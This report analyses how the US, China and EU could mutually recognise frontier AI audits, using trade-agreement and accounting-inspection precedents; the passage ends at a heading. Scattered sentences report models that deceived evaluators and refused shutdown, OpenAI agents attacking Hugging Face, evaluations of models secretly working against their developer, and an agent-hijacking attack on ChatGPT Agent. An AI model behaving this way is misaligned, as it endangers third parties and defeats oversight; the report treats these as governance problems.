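In their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), the European Community and the United States agreed to accept foreign auditors. Its six annexes covered telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicine factories and medical devices. Each side agreed to accept assessments by the other side's approved bodies, made against the importing side's rules. Under Article 4, this did not mean accepting the other side's standards.

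Several terms of the EU-US mutual recognition agreement would suit an AI agreement. Its telecoms annex set a 24-month trial period for each side to evaluate the other's test reports before it had to rely on them. A regulator that found a product dangerous could take it off the market immediately, but had to inform the other side and give its reasons within 15 days. Neither side had to accept a third country's assessors just because the other did.

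Negotiations took four years. According to the OECD, only three of the six annexes came into operation, covering about a fifth of the trade that all six were meant to cover. The three were telecoms, electromagnetic compatibility and boats, and the boats annex stopped working in 2006 after the EU added requirements on emissions and energy efficiency. The annexes on electrical safety, medicines and medical devices stalled.

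The annexes that stalled depended on two American regulators with strong traditions of independence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines and medical devices, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees safety at work, including electrical equipment. Nicolaidis and Shaffer write that trade officials pushed for the agreement and the agencies then obstructed it where they thought it might compromise their missions. Commercial interests also contributed, because laboratories that OSHA had already approved had a fairly protected market and nothing to gain from European competitors. The negotiators had made full operation of the telecoms annex conditional on acceptance of enough laboratories under the electrical annex, but the electrical annex still stalled.

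Mutual recognition eventually succeeded for medicines. The 1998 *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* required only that the two inspection systems be "sufficiently comparable", not identical. Even so, the EU and US never fully implemented it, according to a note by the European Medicines Agency. They amended it in 2017 after years of pilot projects on inspections. The FDA then assessed the regulator of each EU country and had recognised all 28 by July 2019, according to *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections* (2019) by FAMHP, the Belgian medicines agency. The two sides added veterinary medicines in 2023, and the FDA has so far assessed 18 EU veterinary regulators, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

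The United States and the European Union, though friendly, took 21 years to rely fully on each other's inspections of factories for human medicines, and each still decides for itself which medicines to approve. They succeeded once the FDA could assess its counterparts one by one, a small-scale version of certifying countries. The government experts who test AI models would therefore need a large part in negotiating any AI agreement. A promise by the US Treasury would achieve little if the experts who had to rely on Chinese audits refused to do so.

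The OECD also concludes that mutual recognition is easiest in lightly regulated sectors, where companies need it least because cheaper options, such as a supplier's own declaration, often suffice. In heavily regulated sectors, it works only after the two sides have brought their rules considerably closer. Audits for catastrophic AI risk belong with the heavily regulated sectors, so countries would need to bring their rules closer before recognising each other's audits.

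### Why recognition of IT security stops at a low level

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. Evaluations range from level 1, a basic check that the product works as its documents describe, to level 7, which includes verifying the design mathematically. About 30 countries belong to the Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates. Some issue certificates and others only accept them, so a country can join without having evaluators of its own.

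Under the 2000 version, members accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. The 2014 version lowered the general limit to level 2. Members still recognise evaluations up to level 4 if the evaluators used a "collaborative protection profile", a set of security requirements and tests that experts from several countries wrote together for one type of product.

This is mostly because evaluations at higher levels are harder to compare. At level 4 the evaluators examine source code and look harder for weaknesses, so more depends on their skill, and two laboratories can do quite different work under the same label. Shared profiles reduce that variation. Governments also want their own agencies to evaluate the products that protect their secrets, and the arrangement lets a member refuse a certificate on national security grounds. A smaller group of European countries, which trust each other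 more, has recognised higher levels for products such as smart cards.

China and Russia are outside the arrangement. China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard and uses them in its own certification scheme, but members have no duty to accept Chinese certificates. Using the same standard is therefore not enough for countries to recognise each other's certificates.

An AI agreement would probably also start at a low level, since the two higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues define are not yet feasible. Following the example of the Common Criteria, countries could go deeper by writing detailed common tests for one danger at a time. With a shared test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, they could recognise each other's results long before they agree on what makes a model safe in general. Since such tests can also help people who want to build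 weapons, the experts might have to keep parts of them secret.

### What European and trade law already allow

Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from a "notified body", an assessor that an EU country has designated, before they go on sale. Article 39 says that assessors from a non-EU country may do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the assessors meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The EU keeps its own rules under such an agreement, as it did in 1998.

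An American auditor could not use Article 39 of the EU AI Act to certify a frontier model for Europe. Providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, and notified bodies deal mainly with some biometric systems and with AI in products such as medical devices. Frontier models come under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI. The European Commission supervises their developers directly, and no notified body certifies the models. The EU would need another legal basis for recognising audits of these models.

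Article 6 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept foreign assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. This duty is weak because the importing country judges equivalence itself. The agreement also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition.

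WTO members have identified six ways to get foreign assessments accepted, which the OECD lists:

- governments conclude a mutual recognition agreement;
- certifiers in different countries accept each other's results voluntarily;
- accreditors recognise each other through networks;
- a government designates particular assessors abroad;
- a government accepts foreign results unilaterally;
- the supplier declares that its own product conforms.

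Unilateral acceptance could suit a country that only buys AI. It could accept audits by another country's AI security institute without years of negotiation. But it would get nothing in return and would lose a concession it might have traded for help in collecting damages.

The Technical Barriers to Trade agreement covers goods, but a model that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, which the General Agreement on Trade in Services covers. Article VII of that agreement requires countries that recognise each other's certificates to give other members a chance to negotiate a similar arrangement. An AI agreement should therefore include a procedure for other countries to join.

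Trager and colleagues think trade bans on uncertified countries would probably be lawful, since trade law has exceptions for safety and national security, although they note that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all. WTO judges would ask how important the goal is, how much the ban helps, how much trade it blocks, and whether a milder measure was available. A country whose developer had a safe model could argue that auditing that model would have been a milder measure than banning all of the country's AI. A ban on unaudited models would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on uncertified countries.

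### Forty audits or eight

If eight developers each want to sell in five jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction requires its own audit, the developers need 40 audits. If all five jurisdictions accept a single audit of each developer, the total falls to eight. But the jurisdictions then have to check that each other's audits are trustworthy, and each still reviews its own special requirements.

The table uses invented costs: $5 million for a full audit, $500,000 for a short review of one country's special requirements, and $2 million to check one jurisdiction's audit system. It includes the same eight developers in 30 jurisdictions.

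| Arrangement | Full audits | Short reviews | Checks on audit systems | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 jurisdictions, no recognition | 40 | 0 | 0 | $200 million |
| 5 jurisdictions, each checks the other four | 8 | 32 | 20 | $96 million |
| 5 jurisdictions, a shared body checks each once | 8 | 32 | 5 | $66 million |
| 30 jurisdictions, no recognition | 240 | 0 | 0 | $1,200 million |
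| 30 jurisdictions, each checks the other 29 | 8 | 232 | 870 | $1,896 million |
| 30 jurisdictions, a shared body checks each once | 8 | 232 | 30 | $216 million |

With five jurisdictions, recognition roughly halves the cost even if every government checks every other. With 30, recognition with mutual checks costs more than no recognition. For n developers and m jurisdictions, where an audit costs A, a short review t and a check of one government by another c, recognition with mutual checks saves money only when n × (A − t) is greater than m × c. With these figures, the break-even point is 18 jurisdictions. The rising cost of mutual checks is the best practical argument for a shared body like the one Trager and colleagues propose, though all 30 jurisdictions would need to trust it.

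The real situation is less extreme than in the table, for two reasons. First, frontier developers cluster in a few countries, and nobody needs to check the audit system of a country without any. If all eight developers were in two countries, the other members would have to check only those two, and the total for 30 jurisdictions would fall to $272 million. Second, most of the 30 would never have audited anyone. They would gain information from recognition, and the saving would go to developers.

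Even five audits, at $25 million per developer, would cost little compared with building a frontier model. Developers would probably care more about saving months and showing their secrets to fewer people than about saving the money. For ordinary goods, the OECD notes that large exporters often stay with the assessors they already know, so recognition mainly helps newcomers and occasional exporters.

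### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Recognition makes a lenient auditor more valuable. In the example, an easy pass would open five markets instead of one, so developers would have reason to go wherever the audit was easiest. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), by a transatlantic coalition of consumer groups, warned that loosening oversight in this way makes it easier for industry to evade regulation. There is some evidence of this problem in workers' licensing. The OECD notes that Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, reported concerns about "shopping and hopping" between jurisdictions that recognise each other's occupational registrations.

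The EU tries to prevent this by limiting who competes. Certifiers may compete for customers across the EU, but each member country has only one accreditor, which operates not-for-profit and is reviewed by its peers. The OECD sees no race to the bottom there, because every certifier has to meet the same high level of competence. This works only if accreditors can recognise poor work. Accreditors of laboratories that test kettles have had decades to learn how, but experts still disagree about what a good audit of frontier AI includes.

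Shana Mansbach of Fathom, an American think tank, takes the opposite view of competition. At a panel recorded by Digital Watch, she proposed a market of private verifiers authorised by government. Regulators would define outcomes, such as child safety or the ability to control a system, and verifiers would compete to develop better tests. She expects this to create a "race to the top", which could happen if customers and regulators could tell good verifiers from bad ones. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier, and a developer with a dangerous model would not want the best test. Competition would be safer if the regulator assigned the verifier.

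Even with assigned auditors, a whole country might be lenient, perhaps to help its exporters. The European Community and United States agreed a remedy in 1998. A party that doubts an assessor's competence raises the matter in writing. If the joint committees fail to decide within two periods of ten days, the objecting party can have the assessor suspended. Certificates issued before the suspension generally stay valid, unless a regulator decides otherwise on grounds such as safety. An AI agreement would do better to reopen earlier audits automatically, since a lenient auditor may already have passed a dangerous model.

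TACD also objected that recognition agreements bind the parties' procedures together and make them harder to improve. The 1998 text preserves each side's right to choose its level of protection. But if one side introduces a new assessment requirement and has not recognised the other's assessors for it, the other may suspend its own obligations when it loses market access as a result. AI tests go out of date far faster than tests of electrical goods, so an AI agreement should let members tighten their tests without risking such a suspension, at least for a transition period.

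### Models from outside the agreement

A developer in a non-member country can publish its model's weights for anyone to download. There is no shipment to stop at the border, and the developer may have no office in any member country and no interest in a certificate, so the threat of losing market access does little to deter it. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, so their audits do not solve this problem.

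Members could require companies in their territory, including cloud providers that host other developers' models, to offer only audited models commercially. The licensing rules that Trager and colleagues suggest for large data centres could serve the same purpose. This would cover most ordinary commercial use, but it would not stop a criminal who runs a small enough model on privately owned computers.

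Members can also audit an open model without its developer's help. They should test it without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove those safeguards. Developers in non-member countries can volunteer for an audit. The OECD notes that many recognition agreements have no rules of origin, so a product from a third country can qualify if an approved assessor in a member country certifies it.

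These measures do not recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded, or remove the cost disadvantage for members' developers, who pay for audits that an outside competitor skips. Both problems shrink as more of the countries that build strong open models join, which is a reason to include China even if its audits count for little at first. China may have its own reasons to join. Trager and colleagues point out that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, share an interest in preventing smaller actors from using open models to threaten them.

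## Comparing AI audits in the United States, China and Europe

Mutual recognition requires each party to have audits that the others can recognise. The United States, China and the European Union all test AI models in some way, but "tested before release" could mean a secret examination by an intelligence agency, a check that the model avoids forbidden content, or a report by an evaluator whom the developer hired. The systems differ in who tests, what access the testers have, when they test, which criteria they apply, and whether anyone can block a release.

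### Federal testing in the United States

The main US federal programme rests on an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order does not create a power to license models.

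The White House has no plans to publish the AI model evaluation framework that came out of the order, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Foreign governments therefore cannot read the criteria and would learn little from a model passing the American evaluation. People connected to the order told Axios that it exempts open-source models, according to *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026).

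The US government could keep less of its review secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026) points out that American export rules for encryption have long used public thresholds, such as key lengths, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A public threshold for AI would at least show other countries which American models should have gone through the review. It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, as *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner 2026) notes. If it does, British or European testers could not examine an American model before release.

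The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the U.S. government's civilian AI testing body. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and tests both American and foreign models, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). Developers give CAISI models before release, sometimes with safeguards weakened or removed so that it can see what the models would do without them, as JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* describes.

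CAISI has shown that it can do difficult work. In 2025 it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its experts first thought that attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent. The resulting attack let an attacker take over the product and succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

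The executive order doesn't let CAISI or the NSA block a release, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's export control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things. The Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic at the time, but a different office issued the order, under criteria that the public has never seen, so an importing country could not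 treat the absence of such an order as a sign that a model was safe.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Private evaluators have the deepest access. Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work, and to give the results to an independent board committee. The accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company chooses its own examiner and negotiates the terms.

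Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

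Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, but it is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic can therefore withhold an outside opinion on biological weapons, one of the dangers on which governments could most easily agree.

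In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

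Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the evaluators' teams.

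Access does not help much if evaluators have no time to use it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at the company. They had so much material that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as much worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A foreign government that receives an audit report should therefore ask how many people worked on it, for how long, and what they were allowed to see.

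These evaluators cover training and internal use, which almost no government test does. Their agreements let them publish findings but not stop a release. The agreements also set no common pass mark, so two evaluators could describe similar behaviour in different terms, and a foreign regulator would have no pass or fail result to recognise.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California and New York already require developers to test their most capable models and publish a safety framework and their test results. Neither state requires an independent evaluator, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. States can also act after an incident. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

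In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a proposal to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. CNA reported that the proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. That could make recognition simpler, since a foreign government would deal with one set of American rules, but those rules might be weaker than California's would become.

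In June, Anthropic proposed rules for companies that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

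The company has since offered lawmakers a draft bill, which Politico described and Mother Jones summarised. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or internal use.

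California's law uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. In the draft bill they would determine when the government may step in, which is a much harder test to meet. An audit can find that a model gives useful help with a weapon, but it can rarely find that an attack is imminent. The wording on damage is also open to dispute. Suppose a model adds a 1% chance of an attack that would cost $50 billion. The possible damage is far above $1 billion, but the expected damage is only $500 million, so a court that looked at expected damage would leave the model on the market.

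Anthropic's June framework listed automated AI research as a fourth kind of danger. The draft bill does not make it a ground for blocking a model, but Amodei included it in the legislative principles he published on 30 November. He proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule that ties the pace of development to progress on safety.

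Two proposals by the head of Anthropic would go much further than today's rules. Risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests, and the government could block training if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a shorter, 14-day waiting period voluntarily.

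Amodei's critics disagree about what is missing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz supports audits, but his *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that a company could satisfy the requirement without taking it seriously. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and kept a separate one as its real policy. An agreement would therefore need to require auditors to examine the rules a developer actually follows.

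### Binding rules and voluntary guidance in China

China has the clearest power to keep a product off its market. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The company can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees the filings.

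China's criteria mostly concern the content a service generates. The 2024 technical document for the assessment listed 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that threatens the political system. Assessors had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. An American regulator worried about biological weapons would learn almost nothing from a pass, and recognising the pass would in effect endorse Chinese censorship rules.

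These duties do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything.

China addresses more extreme dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. The national committee for cybersecurity standards published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version sorts risks into five grades and discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators and refused to shut down. For AI agents, it recommends a unique identity, only the permissions needed for the task, and human approval for high-risk actions, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*.

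The framework could matter more than its legal status suggests. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC has not hurried to issue binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and works through the standards committee instead. Guidance can become a national standard and then the basis for rules in particular industries. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, reports that those close to the committee have also proposed eight standards for AI agents, including one on security testing, and want six of them within a year or two. Other countries could use an agreement with China to try to influence these standards while experts are still writing them.

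The China AI Safety and Development Association is the country's closest counterpart to the American and British testing institutes. It brings together existing universities and research institutes and is not a regulator. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it grew out of years of effort by influential Chinese scientists and policy experts who took part in international discussions of AI risk. Another Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) notes that the previous version of the governance framework called for a national system of AI safety assessment, but that the science of measuring these risks is still immature in China and elsewhere.

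### Outside evaluation in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Developers can meet these duties by following the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025.

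Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exemption could become a large loophole while good evaluators are scarce, though it should shrink as the profession grows. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the law still applies to it, and it must show compliance another way.

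Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, request access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the three, only Europe has a published procedure by which a test for catastrophic risk can lead to a recall. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, so a model can be on sale before the AI Office has examined it.

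The code asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but these duties depend on the model reaching the European market. They generally do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

In Britain, which is outside the EU, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block a model's release. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both CAISI and the British institute, so the two could examine the same model before release without a treaty.

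### The answers side by side

| System | Who tests | Access | When | Criteria | Who can block a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal framework | Government experts, with the NSA setting the threshold | The model, in a secure setting | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Classified cyber tests | Nobody under the framework, though Commerce used export controls in June 2026 |
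| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | METR and others whom the company chooses | Internal systems and some staff, with limits | During training and internal use | Separate for each agreement | Only the company |
| Chinese rules for public services | The developer or a firm it hires, with the regulator overseeing | The service and its documents | Before public launch | Published, mostly about content | The CAC |
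| EU law and code of practice | The developer and, under the code, outside evaluators | Set by the developer, though the AI Office can ask for source code | Before and after release | The developer's own risk thresholds, within the code's rules | The Commission, usually after release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government experts | What the developer agrees to | Usually before release | The institute's own tests | Nobody |

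Differences in criteria are the largest obstacle to mutual recognition. A certificate from one row would not show that a model meets the criteria in another, so an agreement that recognised today's tests as equivalent would be mistaken. Timing also matters, because only the private evaluators in the second row routinely examine models that no customer will use, and their access rests on contracts and voluntary promises that the companies could let lapse. A government that wants to know about unreleased foreign models would have to persuade the other side to put that access into law.

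### Getting the same result twice

Testers in two countries may get different results even when they are testing for the same thing. The international network of government AI institutes, launched in November 2024, examined this problem in its first joint exercise. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published, on its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up answers that a supplied text did not support. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques companies use to run a model more cheaply.

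In 2025 members of the network tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Because testing agents was so new, they focused on problems of method and did not try to rank the models. The institutes were on friendly terms, worked on the same tasks and could discuss any strange results with each other. American and Chinese testers would find it harder to resolve disagreements, and each might suspect the other of cheating.

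Some disagreement between audits comes from chance alone. Suppose institutes in two countries each give a model 100 hacking tasks from the same large collection, and the model can solve half of the collection. In about one comparison in 20, their scores will differ by more than 14 percentage points, even if both institutes do everything right. One might report 42% and the other 57%. If the danger threshold is 50%, the first country would pass the model and the second would fail it. If each institute used about 770 tasks, the 14-point margin would fall to 5 points.

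The number of attempts matters even more. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries, a tester will record a 10% success rate when allowing one attempt but 65% when allowing ten independent attempts, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. The 65% figure is usually more relevant because a real attacker can try as often as money allows.

A shared test therefore has to fix the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and set a margin around the threshold. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 50%, only a score of about 41% or lower would be good evidence that a model was below the threshold, and scores from 42% upwards should lead to more testing.

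### The most plausible first overlap

Tests of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks are the best candidates for a first common standard between the United States and China. The two governments have already named these as shared concerns in their talks. Anthropic's draft bill covers both dangers. China's framework 3.0 includes the catastrophic risks on the American list, according to OhmyNews, although it adds many others.

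*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, analyses more than 40 American and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages. It finds strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the reliability and transparency of AI systems. After China published the new framework, a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). American officials have made similar remarks about AI agents.

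This is evidence of what the two countries worry about, but much weaker evidence of whether they would accept each other's tests. Washington would not accept parts of the Chinese list, which includes content that threatens the state's ideology and treats supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk in itself. If negotiators began by trying to agree on a common list of risks, they could spend years arguing about chips and censorship, which is another reason to start with a single test.

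Chinese experts seem open to cooperating on AI evaluations. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on evaluation methods and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But she says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, as *AI Safety in China* reports in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. So American experts could not hand over a finished test and ask Beijing to adopt it.

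Testers can check the result of a cyber test directly, because the model either breaks into a practice computer or it doesn't. But the American federal cyber tests are classified, and the NSA is unlikely to show them to China. Biological tests are less closely tied to military secrets, though experts have to judge whether the model's advice would help.

A sensible first exercise would use a model with published weights, such as a Chinese one that American testers can download. Both sides would run the same moderately sensitive test on identical copies, swap their full results and explain any difference. Neither would need to give the other access to its laboratories or secret models. If the scores agreed, each side would have some evidence that the other could test competently, but not that it would report honestly on a model only it could see.

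### Expertise without authority

In both the United States and China, the bodies that understand the tests mostly cannot stop a release. CAISI tests models but cannot block them, and the executive order requires only consultation with its parent agency. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the framework. The power the government used in June belongs to the export control bureau. In China, researchers in the AI Safety and Development Association study extreme risks, while the CAC decides which services may launch, largely on other grounds.

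Mandatory tests alone would not close this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require developers to submit every frontier model to CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could proceed if it missed its deadline. The institute concluded that CAISI's capacity would limit the rule's effectiveness. If CAISI could finish 24 evaluations a year and developers released 40 models, 16 would reach the market without a completed test, and a foreign government relying on the rule might not know which ones.

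The gap makes it hard to decide who should sign. If CAISI and the Chinese association signed an agreement, they could compare methods well, but neither could promise that a failed test would keep a model off the market. If the Treasury and China's foreign ministry signed, they could make political promises about tests they do not run, which is close to what trade officials did in the EU-US agreement of 1998. An agreement should name two bodies for each country, one that tests models and one that can keep them off the market, and should state what the second must do, and by when, after the first reports a failure.

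## Checking another country's auditors

Once an agreement names the bodies that test models, each government has to check whether the other's testers are honest and competent. The United States and China already do this for financial audits and, to a smaller extent, for aircraft.

### American inspectors and Chinese accounting firms

A company that sells shares in the United States needs an accounting firm to audit its accounts. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation, to inspect those firms. Its inspectors check whether the auditors did their job, which is close to what an AI agreement would need. The board works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept it out for more than a decade, citing national security and confidentiality (Malay Mail, 2022).

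In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB found three years in a row that Chinese authorities were blocking its inspections, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would have to ban trading in the companies that used the blocked auditors. The PCAOB first made this finding in 2021. It said the 15 accounting firms it named had audited 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion.

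China signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) notes that American officials had been seeking access for nearly 20 years. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists the three main terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors see the complete audit papers and can keep what they need.
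- Inspectors can interview and take testimony from everyone who worked on the audits.

The board tested whether the signed agreement gave it access in practice. According to PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) of 15 December, it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The staff picked from the kinds of audits that China had previously closed to them, including those of large state-owned companies, and added one audit after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. They also asked for two transfers of documents, one of them halfway through, to check whether the papers would leave Chinese control. Both arrived on time, and the board then voted to withdraw its finding of obstruction.

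The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits: all four at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2023). In these cases, the auditor had signed off without enough evidence. The rate across all firms the board inspected was 46% in 2023, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The board's chair, Erica Williams, said such high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection.

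PwC Hong Kong fairly pointed out that the inspectors had not found a wrong opinion on any company's accounts (CNN, 2023). The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. The equivalent for AI would be a re-check that finds the auditor ran too few tests. The model might still be safe, but the certificate would no longer be good evidence that it was.

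The inspectors' presence also brought out information that the firms had kept quiet. Between 2018 and 2020, more than 1,000 people at PwC Hong Kong shared answers to internal tests on American auditing rules. The firm says it reported the matter itself. But according to the PCAOB's order, quoted in Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions three Chinese firms, including PwC affiliates*, the firm gave the full details only in September 2022, when the first inspectors arrived and asked. The board fined PwC's Hong Kong and mainland firms $7 million in total.

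### Four years of access

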